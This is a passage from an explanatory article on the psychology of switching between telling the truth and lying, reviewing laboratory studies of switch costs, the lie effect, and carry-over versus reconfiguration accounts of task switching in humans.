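# Switching costs between truthful and deceptive answers, and whether practice removes them

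## What is a switching cost, and how is lying studied in the laboratory?

A switching cost, or switch cost, is the loss of speed and accuracy just after a person changes from one task to another. Psychologists have measured it since the 1920s, mostly with simple exercises such as mental arithmetic or sorting letters and digits. Telling the truth and lying are also two different tasks, which can require opposite answers to the same question. Someone who alternates between them may be slow both because lying takes longer than telling the truth and because switching tasks takes longer than repeating one.

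In this example, a person answers five yes/no questions and is told to give, in order, a truth, a truth, a lie, a lie and a truth. Experimenters call each question with its answer a trial. A trial is a switch if its task (lying or telling the truth) differs from the previous trial's, and a repetition if it is the same. The reaction times below, in milliseconds (ms), are invented.

| Trial | Answer | Type of trial | Reaction time |
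|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truth | neither (nothing precedes it) | not counted |
| 2 | truth | repetition | 900 ms |
| 3 | lie | switch | 1,150 ms |
| 4 | lie | repetition | 1,000 ms |
| 5 | truth | switch | 1,050 ms |

### Switch cost, mixing cost and residual switch cost

The switch cost is the average reaction time on switch trials minus the average on repetition trials. Here the switches average 1,100 ms and the repetitions 950 ms, so the switch cost is 150 ms. The same subtraction works for error rates. A real experiment needs many trials of each type because single reaction times vary a lot.

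On a switch trial, a person changes task set, which is the rules, goals and response settings they hold ready for one task. *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), describes a task set as the organisation of mental processes that lets a person act as the task requires, including which stimuli matter, which responses are allowed and which response goes with which stimulus. The rule for telling the truth is to press the key that matches the facts, and the rule for lying is to press the other key. *Lie, truth, lie* (2015) reports experiments that directly measured the cost of switching between these two task sets.

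The first experiments of this type used arithmetic rather than lies. In 1927, Jersild gave people lists of numbers. On some lists they added 6 to every number or subtracted 3 from every number, and on others they alternated between the two. Experiments with many pairs of tasks have since found that people are slower on mixed lists than on uniform ones. But a mixed list also requires people to keep two sets of rules in mind throughout, which alone could slow them down even if switching took no time.

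Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, avoided this problem by putting switches and repetitions into the same block of trials. They showed a letter and a digit together in one of four squares on a screen. In the upper squares participants judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the lower squares whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The pair moved clockwise from trial to trial, so participants made two digit judgements, then two letter judgements, and so on. The memory load was the same on every trial, yet participants were slower and less accurate on the first trial of each task, even though the tasks were easy, they knew the order in advance, and the position on the screen reminded them of it.

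Jersild's design also picks up a mixing cost, which is the difference in response time between repetition trials in a mixed block and trials in a block with only one task. Suppose the person in the table averages 750 ms in blocks made up entirely of truths or entirely of lies. Repetition trials in the mixed block averaged 950 ms, so the mixing cost is 200 ms, even though the task on those trials is the same as on the trial before. LaPlume and colleagues (2022) attribute the mixing cost to the extra load on memory and the need to stay ready for a change of task, and they note that it tends to be larger than the switch cost. People who might have to lie at any moment could therefore be slower to answer truthfully, even during an unbroken run of truthful answers.

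Some of the switch cost disappears when people have time to prepare, and the part that remains even with ample time is called the residual switch cost. Suppose the person in the table now sees the instruction to lie or tell the truth two seconds before each question, and their response times drop to 960 ms on switch trials and 880 ms on repetition trials. Their switch cost has fallen from 150 ms to a residual 80 ms.

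In an experiment reported in *Introspection is not always blind to the costs of multitasking* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2019), 48 volunteers judged digits either as odd or even, or as smaller or larger than 5. On the second of two successive judgements, they took 746 ms after a change of task and 520 ms after a repetition, and they made errors on 11.2 per cent of switches and 7.5 per cent of repetitions. The pause before each digit was 50 ms in half of the experiment and 600 ms in the other half, and the switch cost fell from 267 ms with the shorter pause to 185 ms with the longer one. An even longer pause might have reduced it further. But Monsell concludes in his review *Task switching* (2003) that preparation reduces the cost without eliminating it. Kiesel and colleagues report the same as the usual result, though they cite one set of experiments in which the residual cost sometimes vanished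 when the cue disappeared from the screen after a fraction of a second.

### The Sheffield lie test

Most of the relevant timing data on truth and lies come from a procedure that Sean Spence and colleagues at the University of Sheffield devised in 2001 for a brain-imaging study. According to Millisecond's *Sheffield Lie Test (SLT)*, which accompanies a software version of the test, participants first answered 36 everyday questions truthfully, such as whether they had made their bed that day. They then answered every question twice more, once with the instruction to lie and once with the instruction to tell the truth. Researchers can therefore compare a lie and a truth told in response to the same question, so a question that is longer, or whose answer is harder to remember, slows both alike.

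*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version in detail. The participants, students at Ghent University, first gave honest answers to 72 yes/no questions about what they had done that day ("Did you drink water?"). The experimenters kept these answers as the record of the truth. In the test, a question appeared on a screen with the words YES and NO at the sides, both in blue or both in yellow. For half of the participants, blue meant "tell the truth" and yellow meant "lie", and for the others it was the reverse. The participant pressed one key for yes or another for no, and the computer recorded the answer and how long it took.

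A correct lie is the opposite of the answer on record. If a participant drank water and sees the question with the labels in the lying colour, they have to press "no". Pressing "yes" would be honest, but it counts as an error, and the experimenters leave it out when they average the reaction times. The test therefore measures how quickly and reliably people can produce a false answer on demand, not whether they are willing to deceive.

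A participant could make the task easier by treating the "yes" key as the "no" key whenever the lying colour appears, and then answering honestly with the keys swapped. To discourage this, the experimenters mix in catch trials, in which the word "yes" or "no" replaces the question and the participant must press the key with that meaning, whatever the colour. Anyone who has mentally swapped the keys will get these trials wrong or have to swap back. *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*, a replication study that used a similar task, gives the same reason for including catch trials. In the Ghent experiment, one trial in five was a catch trial before the training began.

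In this test, the key that is correct for a truthful answer is always wrong for a lie. This makes it a rather severe case of task switching, since in the classic experiments with digits, some stimuli have the same correct key in both tasks.

In the Sheffield lie test, how often participants switch between truth and lies depends on how the experimenter orders the colours. If the colours come in random order and equally often, about half of the trials are switches. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* describes a version in which the colour changed only after every six trials, so five out of six trials were repetitions.

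### How large the lie effect is

The lie effect is how much slower, or more error-prone, lying is than telling the truth in the same experiment. In the table at the start, the lies average 1,075 ms and the truths 975 ms, so the lie effect is 100 ms. In the Ghent experiment, before training, the three groups had average lie effects of 148, 163 and 222 ms and made between 4 and 5 percentage points more errors when they lied. The standard deviations of the reaction-time effects were about as large as the averages or larger, so the effect varied widely between participants.

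The best source on how much longer lies usually take than truths is *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier work. It covers 114 studies with 3,307 participants, all with computer-timed answers and at least 20 trials each for truth and for lies. Across the studies that reported reaction times in full, lies took 115 ms longer than truths. The difference was 180 ms for the Sheffield test alone (95 per cent confidence interval 151 to 209 ms) and 49 ms for the Concealed Information Test, in which participants deny that they recognise certain items.

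Suchotzki and colleagues also expressed the result as a standardised difference, d, which is the average slowing divided by the standard deviation of that slowing across participants. They found a d of 1.256, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and adding estimates for 23 such studies lowered d to 1.049. The size of the effect also varied widely between studies. Still, after the researchers excluded one extreme outlier, in which "yes" answers were rare and always truthful, none of the remaining 114 studies found lying to be significantly faster than telling the truth. A second meta-analysis, *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* by Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, covered 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, with 792 participants in total. It also found truth telling consistently faster.

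The lie effect is thus well established. But Suchotzki and colleagues did not code how often participants in each study had to switch between telling the truth and lying. Their 180 ms is an average over both switch and repetition trials, so it does not measure the switch cost.

### Why the lie effect and the switch cost can move separately

The invented experiment has four reaction times, one for each combination of truth or lie with repetition or switch. The switch cost compares the two switch times with the two repetition times, and the lie effect compares the two lie times with the two truth times. Practice could change one of these effects without changing the other.

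| | Truth, repetition | Truth, switch | Lie, repetition | Lie, switch | Switch cost | Lie effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 900 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 150 | 100 |
| Practice speeds up lying only | 900 | 1,050 | 900 | 1,050 | 150 | 0 |
| Practice speeds up changing only | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

In the middle row, lying has become as quick as telling the truth, but the person is still 150 ms slower at every switch between the two, in either direction. A researcher who looked only at the lie effect would miss this delay and might conclude that practice had made deception effortless. In the bottom row, switching no longer slows the person down, but the lie effect does not reflect this improvement.

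This clean separation holds only while truths and lies are equally common. Let *p* be the share of lies, in random order, let *c* be the switch cost, the same in both directions, and let *L* be the lie effect on repetition trials alone. A lie follows a truth with probability 1 − *p*, so the average lie contains (1 − *p*)*c* of switch cost. A truth follows a lie with probability *p*, so the average truth contains *pc*. Subtracting one from the other gives

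measured lie effect = *L* + *c*(1 − 2*p*).

When half the answers are lies, the second term is zero and the measured effect is 100 ms, as in the table. When a quarter are lies, the effect rises to 175 ms, because most lies are now switches and most truths are repetitions. When three quarters are lies, it falls to 25 ms. The four basic reaction times are the same in all three cases. In *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) considered this a possible explanation for the truth proportion effect, the finding in *The ease of lying* (2011) that frequent truth telling makes lying harder and frequent lying makes it easier.

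A change in the lie effect is hard to interpret without knowing how the trials were ordered. If a quarter of the answers are lies and the effect shrinks from 175 to 100 ms after practice, the participants may have become faster at lying, or the switch cost may have disappeared while lying itself stayed just as slow. Separate averages for switches and repetitions would distinguish these possibilities, but most experiments on practice in lying have reported only the lie effect.

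### What instructed lies leave out

In ordinary usage, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead someone. Participants in the Sheffield test mislead nobody, since the experimenter has told them to lie and knows the truth. Förster (2019) explains the reason for this design in *Searching for truth in dishonesty*, a doctoral thesis on the mental processes behind lying. Honest and dishonest answers have the same, mostly neutral, consequences, so a difference in speed must come from producing the answer and not from fear of being caught or hope of a reward. The design also makes the test less realistic. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* points out that studies of this type lack self-initiated behaviour, which is central to deception in real life.

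Some experiments give participants some choice about when to lie. In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, Verschuere and in 't Hout (2016) let participants decide on certain trials whether to lie. Participants announced the decision with a key press before the question appeared, so that a chosen lie could not be confused with a mistake. Choice alone probably does not remove the switch cost, since Kiesel and colleagues report that robust costs remain in ordinary task-switching experiments when participants decide for themselves which task to do next.

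Each lie is also just a single key press, so participants don't have to invent a story, remember earlier lies or watch the listener's reaction, all of which could slow down a real lie. On the other hand, real liars are rarely told to answer as fast as they can. Two older meta-analyses of interviews, which Suchotzki and colleagues discuss, found almost no difference in response time between liars and truth tellers (d = 0.02 and 0.13), though many of those studies used stopwatches and took only a few measurements per person. People can also hide the difference in computer-timed tests by slowing down their truthful answers. In 17 studies that told participants how such a test works or how to beat it, the average difference was small (d = 0.128) and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

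## Does alternating between truth and lies slow people down?

People answer more slowly and make more mistakes just after switching between telling the truth and lying. For years, deception researchers mixed truths and lies in their experiments without comparing answers that followed a switch with those that didn't, and the few relevant findings gave little reason to expect a difference.

In 2009, Christ and colleagues pooled 12 brain-imaging studies of deception and compared the active regions with those used for working memory, for holding back a response and for task switching. Deception shared regions with working memory and with holding back a response, but few with task switching. Emma Williams, reviewing this work in *Lies and Cognition* (doctoral thesis, Cardiff University, 2012), notes that there were too few studies to limit the maps for deception and task switching to particular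 experimental tasks, which could have blurred a real overlap. A later review, *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, cites the same meta-analysis as evidence that the regions do overlap, but Williams quotes Christ and colleagues questioning whether task switching contributes to deception at all.

In 2009, Osman and colleagues had people read about an event and answer questions on it in two sessions. Some participants told the truth in the first session and lied in the second, while others lied in both. In the second session, the two groups lied at about the same speed. But the first group switched only once, between sessions, and a switch cost falls mainly on the first answer after a change, so averaging over a whole session would hide it. To measure the cost, experimenters have to make people switch back and forth many times.

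### Experiments with yes/no questions

*Lie, truth, lie* reports two experiments on switching between truthful and deceptive answers. Participants answered questions about things they had just done in the laboratory in one experiment, and about neutral facts from their own lives in the other. In both, they were slower and less accurate when they switched between lying and telling the truth than when they gave the same type of answer twice in a row. The increases in reaction time and errors were as large for switches from truth to lie as for switches from lie to truth.

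Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2015) appear to have reused the data from the experiment on laboratory activities for another purpose in *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, which describes the experiment in more detail. A footnote in *Lie, truth, lie* attributes small differences between the two papers' results to different rules for discarding outliers. Thirty-six students carried out 10 of 20 simple activities, such as throwing a ball or drawing a triangle. They then indicated on a computer which of the 20 they had done, so that the experimenters could check that they remembered correctly. In the lie test that followed, each question came up 32 times, 16 times with the YES and NO labels in the colour for truth and 16 in the colour for lying. About half of the 640 trials were switches. Each of the four blocks opened with an extra question, which the experimenters did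 not count because no question came before it.

Each question appeared 300 ms after the previous answer, and only the colour of the labels showed whether to lie, so participants could not prepare for a change. They took about 1.5 seconds to answer on average and got between 5 and 6 per cent of the questions wrong. Lies took roughly 140 ms longer than truths and produced 3 to 4 percentage points more errors. The delay for lies varied widely between people, averaging 28 ms in the less affected half of the group and 253 ms in the other half.

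An experimenter can change the share of switches unintentionally. In another experiment by Debey and colleagues, with 54 students, the software's default settings limited how often the same instruction could repeat, so 75 per cent of trials were switches.

Foerster, Wirth and colleagues (2016), in *The dishonest mind set in sequence*, ran four experiments with simple yes/no questions. They found robust switch costs between honest and dishonest answers when one question promptly followed another. A programming error made some questions appear more often than others, but question frequency did not change the pattern, and a second experiment with fixed frequencies gave the same result.

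That second experiment, with 31 participants in the analysis, also placed an unrelated task between each question and the next. The switch costs remained. For example, people were still slower to answer truthfully if they had lied before the unrelated task than if they had told the truth. A readiness to lie or to tell the truth therefore outlasts at least a brief interruption.

Foerster and colleagues also describe participants as adopting a more liberal response criterion in the unrelated task after lying, meaning they were readier to respond on limited evidence. In one experiment in *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty*, 64 people answered a question honestly or dishonestly and then responded to a tone. They responded more slowly to the tone after a lie than after a truth (d = 0.44), with no difference in errors. The experimenters infer that people keep checking a dishonest answer after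 giving it. The two results do not match well, since people who act on less evidence should become faster and less accurate. But in both cases a lie affected the next response, which had nothing to do with honesty, and this complicates comparing the cost of switching from truth to lies with the cost of switching from lies to truth.

A small University of Tasmania study, *Deception detection using a task switching paradigm* (S. A. Williams, 2017), compared lying with an ordinary switching task in the same 16 people. Participants memorised a list of objects and then lied or told the truth about whether particular objects were on it. They also switched between judging the environment of similar objects and judging their direction. Both tasks produced significant switch costs. In both, electrical activity recorded from the scalp was also more negative on switches than on repetitions, at similar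 times between 500 and 600 ms after the object appeared.

This similarity in timing suggests that people switch between truth and lies using the same processes they use to switch between other tasks. But sixteen people is a small sample for a claim about brain potentials, and different processes can produce similar waves at similar times. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars* cites related work in which people who were better at task switching also took less time to lie. When researchers assessed the reliability of people's statements instead of timing them, skill at switching made no difference.

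### Lying about the colour of a square

The most detailed figures come from Emma Williams, who used a simpler task. The word LIE or TRUTH appeared on a screen, and the participant pressed L or T to show they had understood it. A coloured square then appeared, and the participant said its colour aloud, or named a different colour if told to lie. A microphone registered when the answer began. Participants didn't have to read a question or search their memory, so most answers came in under a second.

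Williams and colleagues designed the first four experiments below for other purposes, and Williams later sorted the trials into switches and repetitions. The last one, Experiment 6 in the thesis, is the only one designed to measure switching. Its 18 participants completed pairs of trials in random order, with 52 pairs for each of the four possible sequences of truth and lie, and only the second trial of each pair counted. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds, and the switching costs were calculated before rounding.

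| Experiment | People | Possible colours | Truth after truth | Truth after lie | Cost of changing to truth | Lie after lie | Lie after truth | Cost of changing to a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 | 746 | 834 | 88 | 810 | 857 | 47 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | 658 | 719 | 62 | 761 | 769 | 8 |
| 3 | 36 | 2 or 3 | 759 | 859 | 100 | 879 | 922 | 43 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 or 4 | 689 | 751 | 62 | 879 | 859 | −19 |
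| 6 | 18 | 3 | 691 | 760 | 69 | 879 | 943 | 64 |

Switching from a lie to the truth slowed people by a statistically significant amount in all five experiments. Switching from the truth to a lie did so only in Experiments 1 and 3, and in Experiment 4 people were, if anything, slightly faster to lie after a truth than after another lie. Weighted by the number of participants, the average slowdown was about 78 ms for a switch to the truth and 25 ms for a switch to a lie.

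Errors were rare in Experiment 6, where each of the four sequences contributed 936 counted trials across all participants. Participants made 31 errors on lies after a truth (3.3 per cent) and none on lies after a lie. On truths, they made 21 errors after a lie (2.2 per cent) and 12 after a truth (1.3 per cent). Changing to a lie therefore raised the error rate more than changing to the truth did, the opposite of the pattern in most of the reaction times. The counts are too small to be strong evidence, and errors were not equally easy to make on lies and truths, because with three colours two answers count as a correct lie but only one is true.

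The switch costs in Experiment 6 also did not shrink as the session went on. In the first half, they were 63 ms for both truths and lies. In the second half, they were 74 ms for truths and 66 ms for lies.

### How much of the cost is specific to lying?

A person who lies in a yes/no test has to reverse the true answer. So does someone told to give the opposite of the correct answer in a game with no mention of honesty. The switch cost could come from starting and stopping this reversal and have little to do with dishonesty itself.

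Foerster and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment by adding a control condition, and they traced most of the effects they had observed to negation. Part of the switch cost may still be specific to dishonesty, but the larger part would probably arise in any task that required people to alternate between correct and reversed answers. Foerster and colleagues call negation an inherent mechanism of dishonesty. On that view, the switch cost is a real effect of lying, because a person who falsely denies something cannot avoid it, even though it is not unique to lying.

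In the colour experiments reported in *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013), reversing the truth was enough to produce a lie only when there were two possible colours. If the square was red, the lie had to be "blue". With three colours, participants had to choose between two false answers. In Experiment 3, lies took 866 ms with two colours and 937 ms with three, while truths took about 810 ms in both conditions.

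In the thesis, switching to a lie added 70 ms with two colours, and switching to the truth added 118 ms. With three colours, switching to a lie added only 19 ms, too little to distinguish from zero, but switching to the truth still added 82 ms. People were therefore slow to return to the truth even when their last lie took more than reversing the true answer. They still had to reject the true colour in order to lie, so negation could still be the source of the delay.

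### Choosing to lie

In most of these experiments, the experimenter told participants when to lie. In Experiments 1 and 2 of the table above, Williams and colleagues let participants decide for themselves on some trials. When the word CHOICE appeared, participants pressed L if they had decided to lie or T if they had decided to tell the truth. They had to choose each option at least ten times. They announced the decision before they saw the square, so the reaction time did not include the time they spent deciding.

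In Experiment 1, people took 759 ms to tell the truth and 823 ms to lie when the experimenters told them which to do. When they chose for themselves, truths took 854 ms and lies 857 ms. Free choice removed the extra time needed to lie, mainly by slowing down the truths. It also made the truths less accurate. Participants gave the wrong colour on 7.9 per cent of the truths they chose to tell, compared with 2.2 per cent of the truths they were told to tell. Their error rate for lies was between 2 and 3 per cent either way.

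Participants might have forgotten what they had chosen, since the screen showed no reminder. In Experiment 2, the letter L or T therefore stayed on the screen for a second before the square appeared. Instructed truths took 669 ms and chosen truths 708 ms, while instructed lies took 763 ms and chosen lies 770 ms. The lie effect fell from 94 ms under instruction to 62 ms under free choice, a smaller drop than before, and again the drop occurred because truths were slower when chosen.

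Williams and colleagues suggest that a person who is free to choose considers both answers and then has to suppress the one they reject. A liar has to suppress the truth in any case, so the choice adds little, but for a truth teller the suppression is an extra step. If this is right, telling the truth loses part of its advantage whenever a person is seriously considering a lie.

These figures concern the lie effect and cannot be used to determine whether choice changes the switch cost. To have enough trials of each type, Williams combined the chosen and instructed trials when calculating switch costs for Experiments 1 and 2, which may have distorted the results. People who try to mix their choices often alternate too much, and if these participants did so, chosen trials were overrepresented among the switches. In Experiment 1, choosing slowed truths by 95 ms and lies by only 34 ms, so the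 imbalance would have inflated the cost of switching to the truth. It cannot fully explain the difference between the two directions, because Experiments 3 and 4 offered no free choice between truth and lies and showed a similar difference.

### Is it harder to change to the truth or to a lie?

Researchers agree that alternating between truth and lies slows people down, and *Are Intelligent People Better Liars* summarises the literature as showing a delay in both directions. They disagree about whether the two delays are equal. *Lie, truth, lie* found equal delays for two sets of questions, but in four of the five Cardiff experiments, the delay was significantly longer when people switched to the truth than when they switched to lying.

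Research on other tasks gives a reason to expect the Cardiff result. Allport, Styles and Hsieh found in 1994 that people lose more time when they switch from a weaker task to a more dominant one than when they do the reverse. They proposed that people have to suppress the dominant task strongly to do the weaker one, and that this suppression carries over into the next trial. If telling the truth is the dominant task, a truth that follows a lie should be especially slow.

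Williams considers two other explanations. The first is that choosing between several possible lies already slows people down, and that delay might hide a switch cost. This fits the difference between two and three colours in Experiment 3, but not Experiment 2, where only one lie was possible and switching to it added just 8 ms. The second is that the true answer interferes with every lie, whatever came before it, whereas a false answer interferes with a truth only if the person has just lied. A lie would then be only slightly faster after another lie than after a truth. *Lie, truth, lie* uses a similar idea, that a lie requires a first step of truth telling, to explain why the switch costs are equal. Because the idea can explain both equal and unequal costs, neither result is strong evidence for it.

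Differences in preparation time may explain part of the disagreement. In the experiment on laboratory activities, participants learned whether to lie from the colour of the response labels, with no earlier instruction, so they could not prepare. In the Cardiff experiments, participants saw the instruction first and confirmed it at their own pace. Foerster and colleagues varied preparation directly in their third experiment and found that time to prepare made the switch costs asymmetrical, which supports this explanation.

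A comparison of the first two Cardiff experiments suggests the same. In Experiment 1, where the square followed the key press at once, changing to a lie slowed people by 47 ms and changing to the truth by 88 ms. In Experiment 2, where the square came a second later, changing to a lie slowed them by 8 ms and changing to the truth by 62 ms. Perhaps people can prepare to lie in advance but cannot fully prepare to be truthful again. However, the experiments had different participants, and the comparison was not planned.

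Experiment 6 does not fit this account. Its participants also confirmed the instruction before they saw the square, but the two costs were nearly equal, at 69 ms for truths and 64 ms for lies, and a direct test found no sign of a difference between them (p = .89). Williams still describes the cost as greater for truths because it was statistically significant for truths (p < .001) but not for lies (p = .13). However, a cost of the same size was harder to detect for lies, because reaction times for lies after a truth varied much more between participants than those for truths after a lie (standard deviations of 261 and 142 ms). The only Cardiff experiment designed for the purpose does not support the asymmetry, although with 18 participants it could easily have missed a moderate one.

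The slowing that follows a lie could also make two equal switch costs look unequal. Suppose that switching in either direction adds *c* to the response time, and that having just lied adds *m* to the next answer, whether that answer is true or false. A truth on a switch trial follows a lie, and a truth on a repetition trial follows a truth, so the measured cost of switching to the truth is *c* + *m*. For lies, the repetition trial is the one that follows a lie, so the measured cost of switching to a lie is *c* − *m*. The Cardiff averages of 78 and 25 ms would result if switching added about 51 ms and a lie delayed the next answer by about 26 ms.

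The tone experiment shows that such a delay can occur, but the explanation doesn't easily fit the results of *Lie, truth, lie*. In the experiment on laboratory activities, the next question came only 300 ms after each answer, sooner than the next square at Cardiff, so any delay after a lie should have been at least as easy to detect. Participants may have recovered from the previous lie while reading the next question.

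Whether the costs are equal also affects the measured lie effect. With separate costs *c*<sub>L</sub> for changing to a lie and *c*<sub>T</sub> for changing to the truth, the earlier formula, in which *L* is the lie effect on repetition trials and *p* the share of lies, becomes

measured lie effect = *L* + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>L</sub> − *p* *c*<sub>T</sub>.

When half of the answers are lies and switching slows lies and truths equally, the delays cancel out. *Lie, truth, lie* therefore concludes that switching does not contribute to the extra time it takes to lie (the lie effect) in a balanced test. If the delays are unequal, half of the difference between them remains. In Cardiff's Experiment 3, lies took 120 ms longer than truths on repetition trials. Switching to a lie added 43 ms and switching to the truth added 100 ms. Subtracting half of that 57 ms difference from 120 ms gives a lie effect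 of about 91 ms over all trials, which agrees with the averages that Williams and colleagues published. Switching therefore hid about a quarter of the lie effect.

Which switch slows people more would also matter in an interview. Williams suggests that interviewers alternate between questions a suspect will probably answer truthfully, such as known biographical facts, and questions about the event under investigation. This should slow a liar overall, because they would have to switch between truth and lies, while an honest suspect would tell the truth throughout. But if switching back to the truth is harder than switching to a lie, much of the added delay will fall on the liar's true answers. The difference in response time between the two sets of questions would then be smaller than if the interviewer had asked them in separate blocks.

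## Why does changing from truth to lies, or back, take time?

Psychologists have two main explanations for switch costs. On Rogers and Monsell's (1995) reconfiguration account, the delay comes from extra work at the start of the new task. People who change tasks must first put together a different task set, while people who repeat a task can reuse the one they have. On Allport, Styles and Hsieh's (1994) carry-over account, also called task-set inertia, the delay comes from the previous task. Its rules stay active for a while after the response, and any rules the person suppressed to carry it out stay suppressed.

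Williams applies both accounts to lying. Suppose a suspect has just falsely denied owning a car and now wants to give their true address. If reconfiguration causes the delay, the suspect is slow because they must replace the task set for lying with the one for telling the truth. If carry-over causes it, they are slow because the processes behind the denial, including the suppression of the truth, are still active and interfere with giving the true address.

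### How the two accounts differ

The accounts predict different effects of preparation. If people need the extra time to set up the next task, a long enough warning of what that task will be should remove the switch cost, because they can do the work in advance. If the cost comes from the previous task, it should fade as time passes after the last response, whether or not the person knows what comes next. The residual switch cost, which remains even after a long warning, is therefore hard to explain under the reconfiguration account. Rogers and Monsell proposed that people can do only part of the work in advance and have to finish it when the stimulus appears.

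Set-up time and suppression lead to opposite predictions about the cost of changing from a weak task to a dominant one. For example, people shown the word "green" printed in red ink can either read the word or name the ink color. Reading is the dominant task because adults have had far more practice at it. *Are some effector systems harder to switch to?*, a study of switching between hand, voice and eye responses, explains that the cost of going back to a dominant task such as reading should be small if it is set-up time, since a well-learned task is easy to set up, but large if it comes from having suppressed that task. Experiments since those of Allport, Styles and Hsieh have typically found a large cost.

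In *The Random Soldier Kinematogram* (2026), participants judged either the colour or the motion of a display, and motion was the easier, dominant task. Switching to motion slowed them more than switching to colour. This difference arose when the motion on the preceding colour trial had conflicted with the correct answer. In a yes/no lie test, the truthful answer conflicts with the required one every time a person lies, so the effects of lying should carry over strongly to the next trial.

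Evans, Herron and Wilding (2015), in *Direct Real-Time Neural Evidence for Task-Set Inertia*, looked for brain activity that carried over from one task to the next. Their participants alternated every two trials between remembering studied material and making a perceptual judgement. An electrical signal that accompanies memory retrieval also appeared on the first perceptual trial, when participants didn't need to remember anything, and was much weaker on the second. This leftover activity correlated with a switching cost in the participants' responses. There is less evidence on lying itself. Williams cites a 2009 imaging study by Fullam and colleagues, who found more activity at the very front of the brain when people told the truth and suggested that these people were switching back to a truthful task set after a lie.

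*Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control* (2025) describes the carry-over and reconfiguration accounts as compatible. Both processes may contribute to the same delay, so evidence for carry-over does not rule out reconfiguration.

People can also show a switch cost after a task they prepared but never performed. *The effect of performing versus preparing a task* (Swainson, Prosser and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which this cost was larger than the cost after a task participants had performed. If the same is true of lying, someone who prepares to lie but then doesn't need to could still be slow to give the next true answer.

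### Why equal costs are a puzzle

Telling the truth seems to be the dominant task. People do it faster than lying, and they are drawn to the true answer even while they lie. In a 2010 experiment by Duran and colleagues, participants answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller towards "yes" or "no" on a large screen. When they lied, their arm movements bent towards the true answer.

On the carry-over account, changing back to the truth should therefore add more time than changing to a lie. On the reconfiguration account, changing to a lie should add more time, because lying is the less familiar task. The equal switching costs in *Lie, truth, lie* fit neither account on its own.

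The proposed explanation is that people must recall the truth before they can lie. Someone who falsely answers "no" to "Are you a student?" would first retrieve the true answer, "yes", and then reverse it. Switching costs could be equal in both directions if liars keep retrieving the true answer and block only the final response, because they would then have little suppression to undo when they returned to telling the truth.

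People's own descriptions of how they lie fit this idea. In a 2003 study by Walczyk and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants reported lying on yes/no questions by saying the opposite of the truth. For open-ended questions, 70 per cent reported using the truth as a cue for inventing the lie. But people often have poor insight into how they think, so these reports are weak evidence.

### Does a lie start from the truth?

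Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014), in *Lying relies on the truth*, tested the idea by adding distracting words to the Sheffield lie test. Twenty-six students answered 20 questions such as "Are you a student?". The colour of the last word in each question showed whether to answer truthfully or lie. Directly above and below that word was YES, NO or a row of hash signs. The students were told to ignore these distractors, but the experimenters made this difficult by moving the last word around the screen from trial to trial.

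Suppose a student has to lie in response to "Are you a student?" by pressing the "no" key. If the truth only interferes with lying, seeing the word YES should slow them down and seeing NO should help. If they have to find the true answer first, YES should help them do that. Debey and colleagues took this logic from a 1977 experiment by Seymour, in which people had to name the season opposite to the one that matched an ink colour. When the ink was yellow, the colour of summer, people found it easier to say "winter" if the printed word was SUMMER than if it was WINTER.

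The table gives the students' average reaction times and error rates.

| Required answer | Hash signs | True answer shown | False answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,078 ms, 8.0% errors | 1,094 ms, 8.1% errors | 1,145 ms, 9.6% errors |
| Lie | 1,263 ms, 13.3% errors | 1,289 ms, 11.2% errors | 1,311 ms, 15.6% errors |

The students lied 22 ms faster when the screen showed the truth than when it showed the false answer they had to give, and their error rate was about 4 percentage points lower. Seeing the truth instead of the false answer sped up truthful answers by 51 ms. The smaller benefit for lies may mean that seeing the true answer sped up the first step but made the reversal harder.

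In a second experiment, with 49 students in the analysis, Debey and colleagues varied how often the distractors showed the truth. When 75 per cent did, students lied 71 ms faster with the true answer on screen than with the false one. When only 25 per cent did, the difference was 11 ms and not statistically significant, although students still made fewer errors with the true answer on screen. People in similar tasks pay more attention to distractors that are usually helpful, so this pattern would be expected if the distractors affect the choice of answer.

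Students lied fastest when they saw hash signs, so the true answer helped only in comparison with the false one. Debey and colleagues argue that hash signs are a poor baseline because they are neither words nor possible answers, and people may process them more easily. Perhaps the false answer hindered the students more than the true one helped them. Even so, the false answer slowed their lies although it was the response they had to give, which is hard to explain if the truth is only an obstacle to lying.

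The experiments support the idea that a lie starts from the truth, at least for unpractised yes/no questions. But Debey and colleagues compared lies with truths, not switches with repetitions, so their results do not show that this first step makes the two switch costs equal.

The costs could also be equal because two unequal parts happen to balance. Let *r* be the time needed to set up the new task set and *s* the delay carried over from the previous task, with L for changes to a lie and T for changes to the truth:

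cost of changing to a lie = *r*<sub>L</sub> + *s*<sub>L</sub>

cost of changing to the truth = *r*<sub>T</sub> + *s*<sub>T</sub>

If setting up the lie takes 30 ms longer than setting up the truth, but carry-over slows the truth by 30 ms more than the lie, the total switch costs are equal. Time to prepare would mainly reduce *r*, leaving a larger cost for changing to the truth. This would fit the first two Cardiff experiments but not Experiment 6. It would also fit the unequal costs that Foerster and colleagues found after preparation, if the larger cost was for changing to the truth.

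### What a lie does to the next response

After telling a lie, people may still be checking it as well as suppressing the truth. They respond more slowly to a tone after a lie, which suggests this checking. *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty* reports three experiments on this, two of which varied the time between the lie and the next task.

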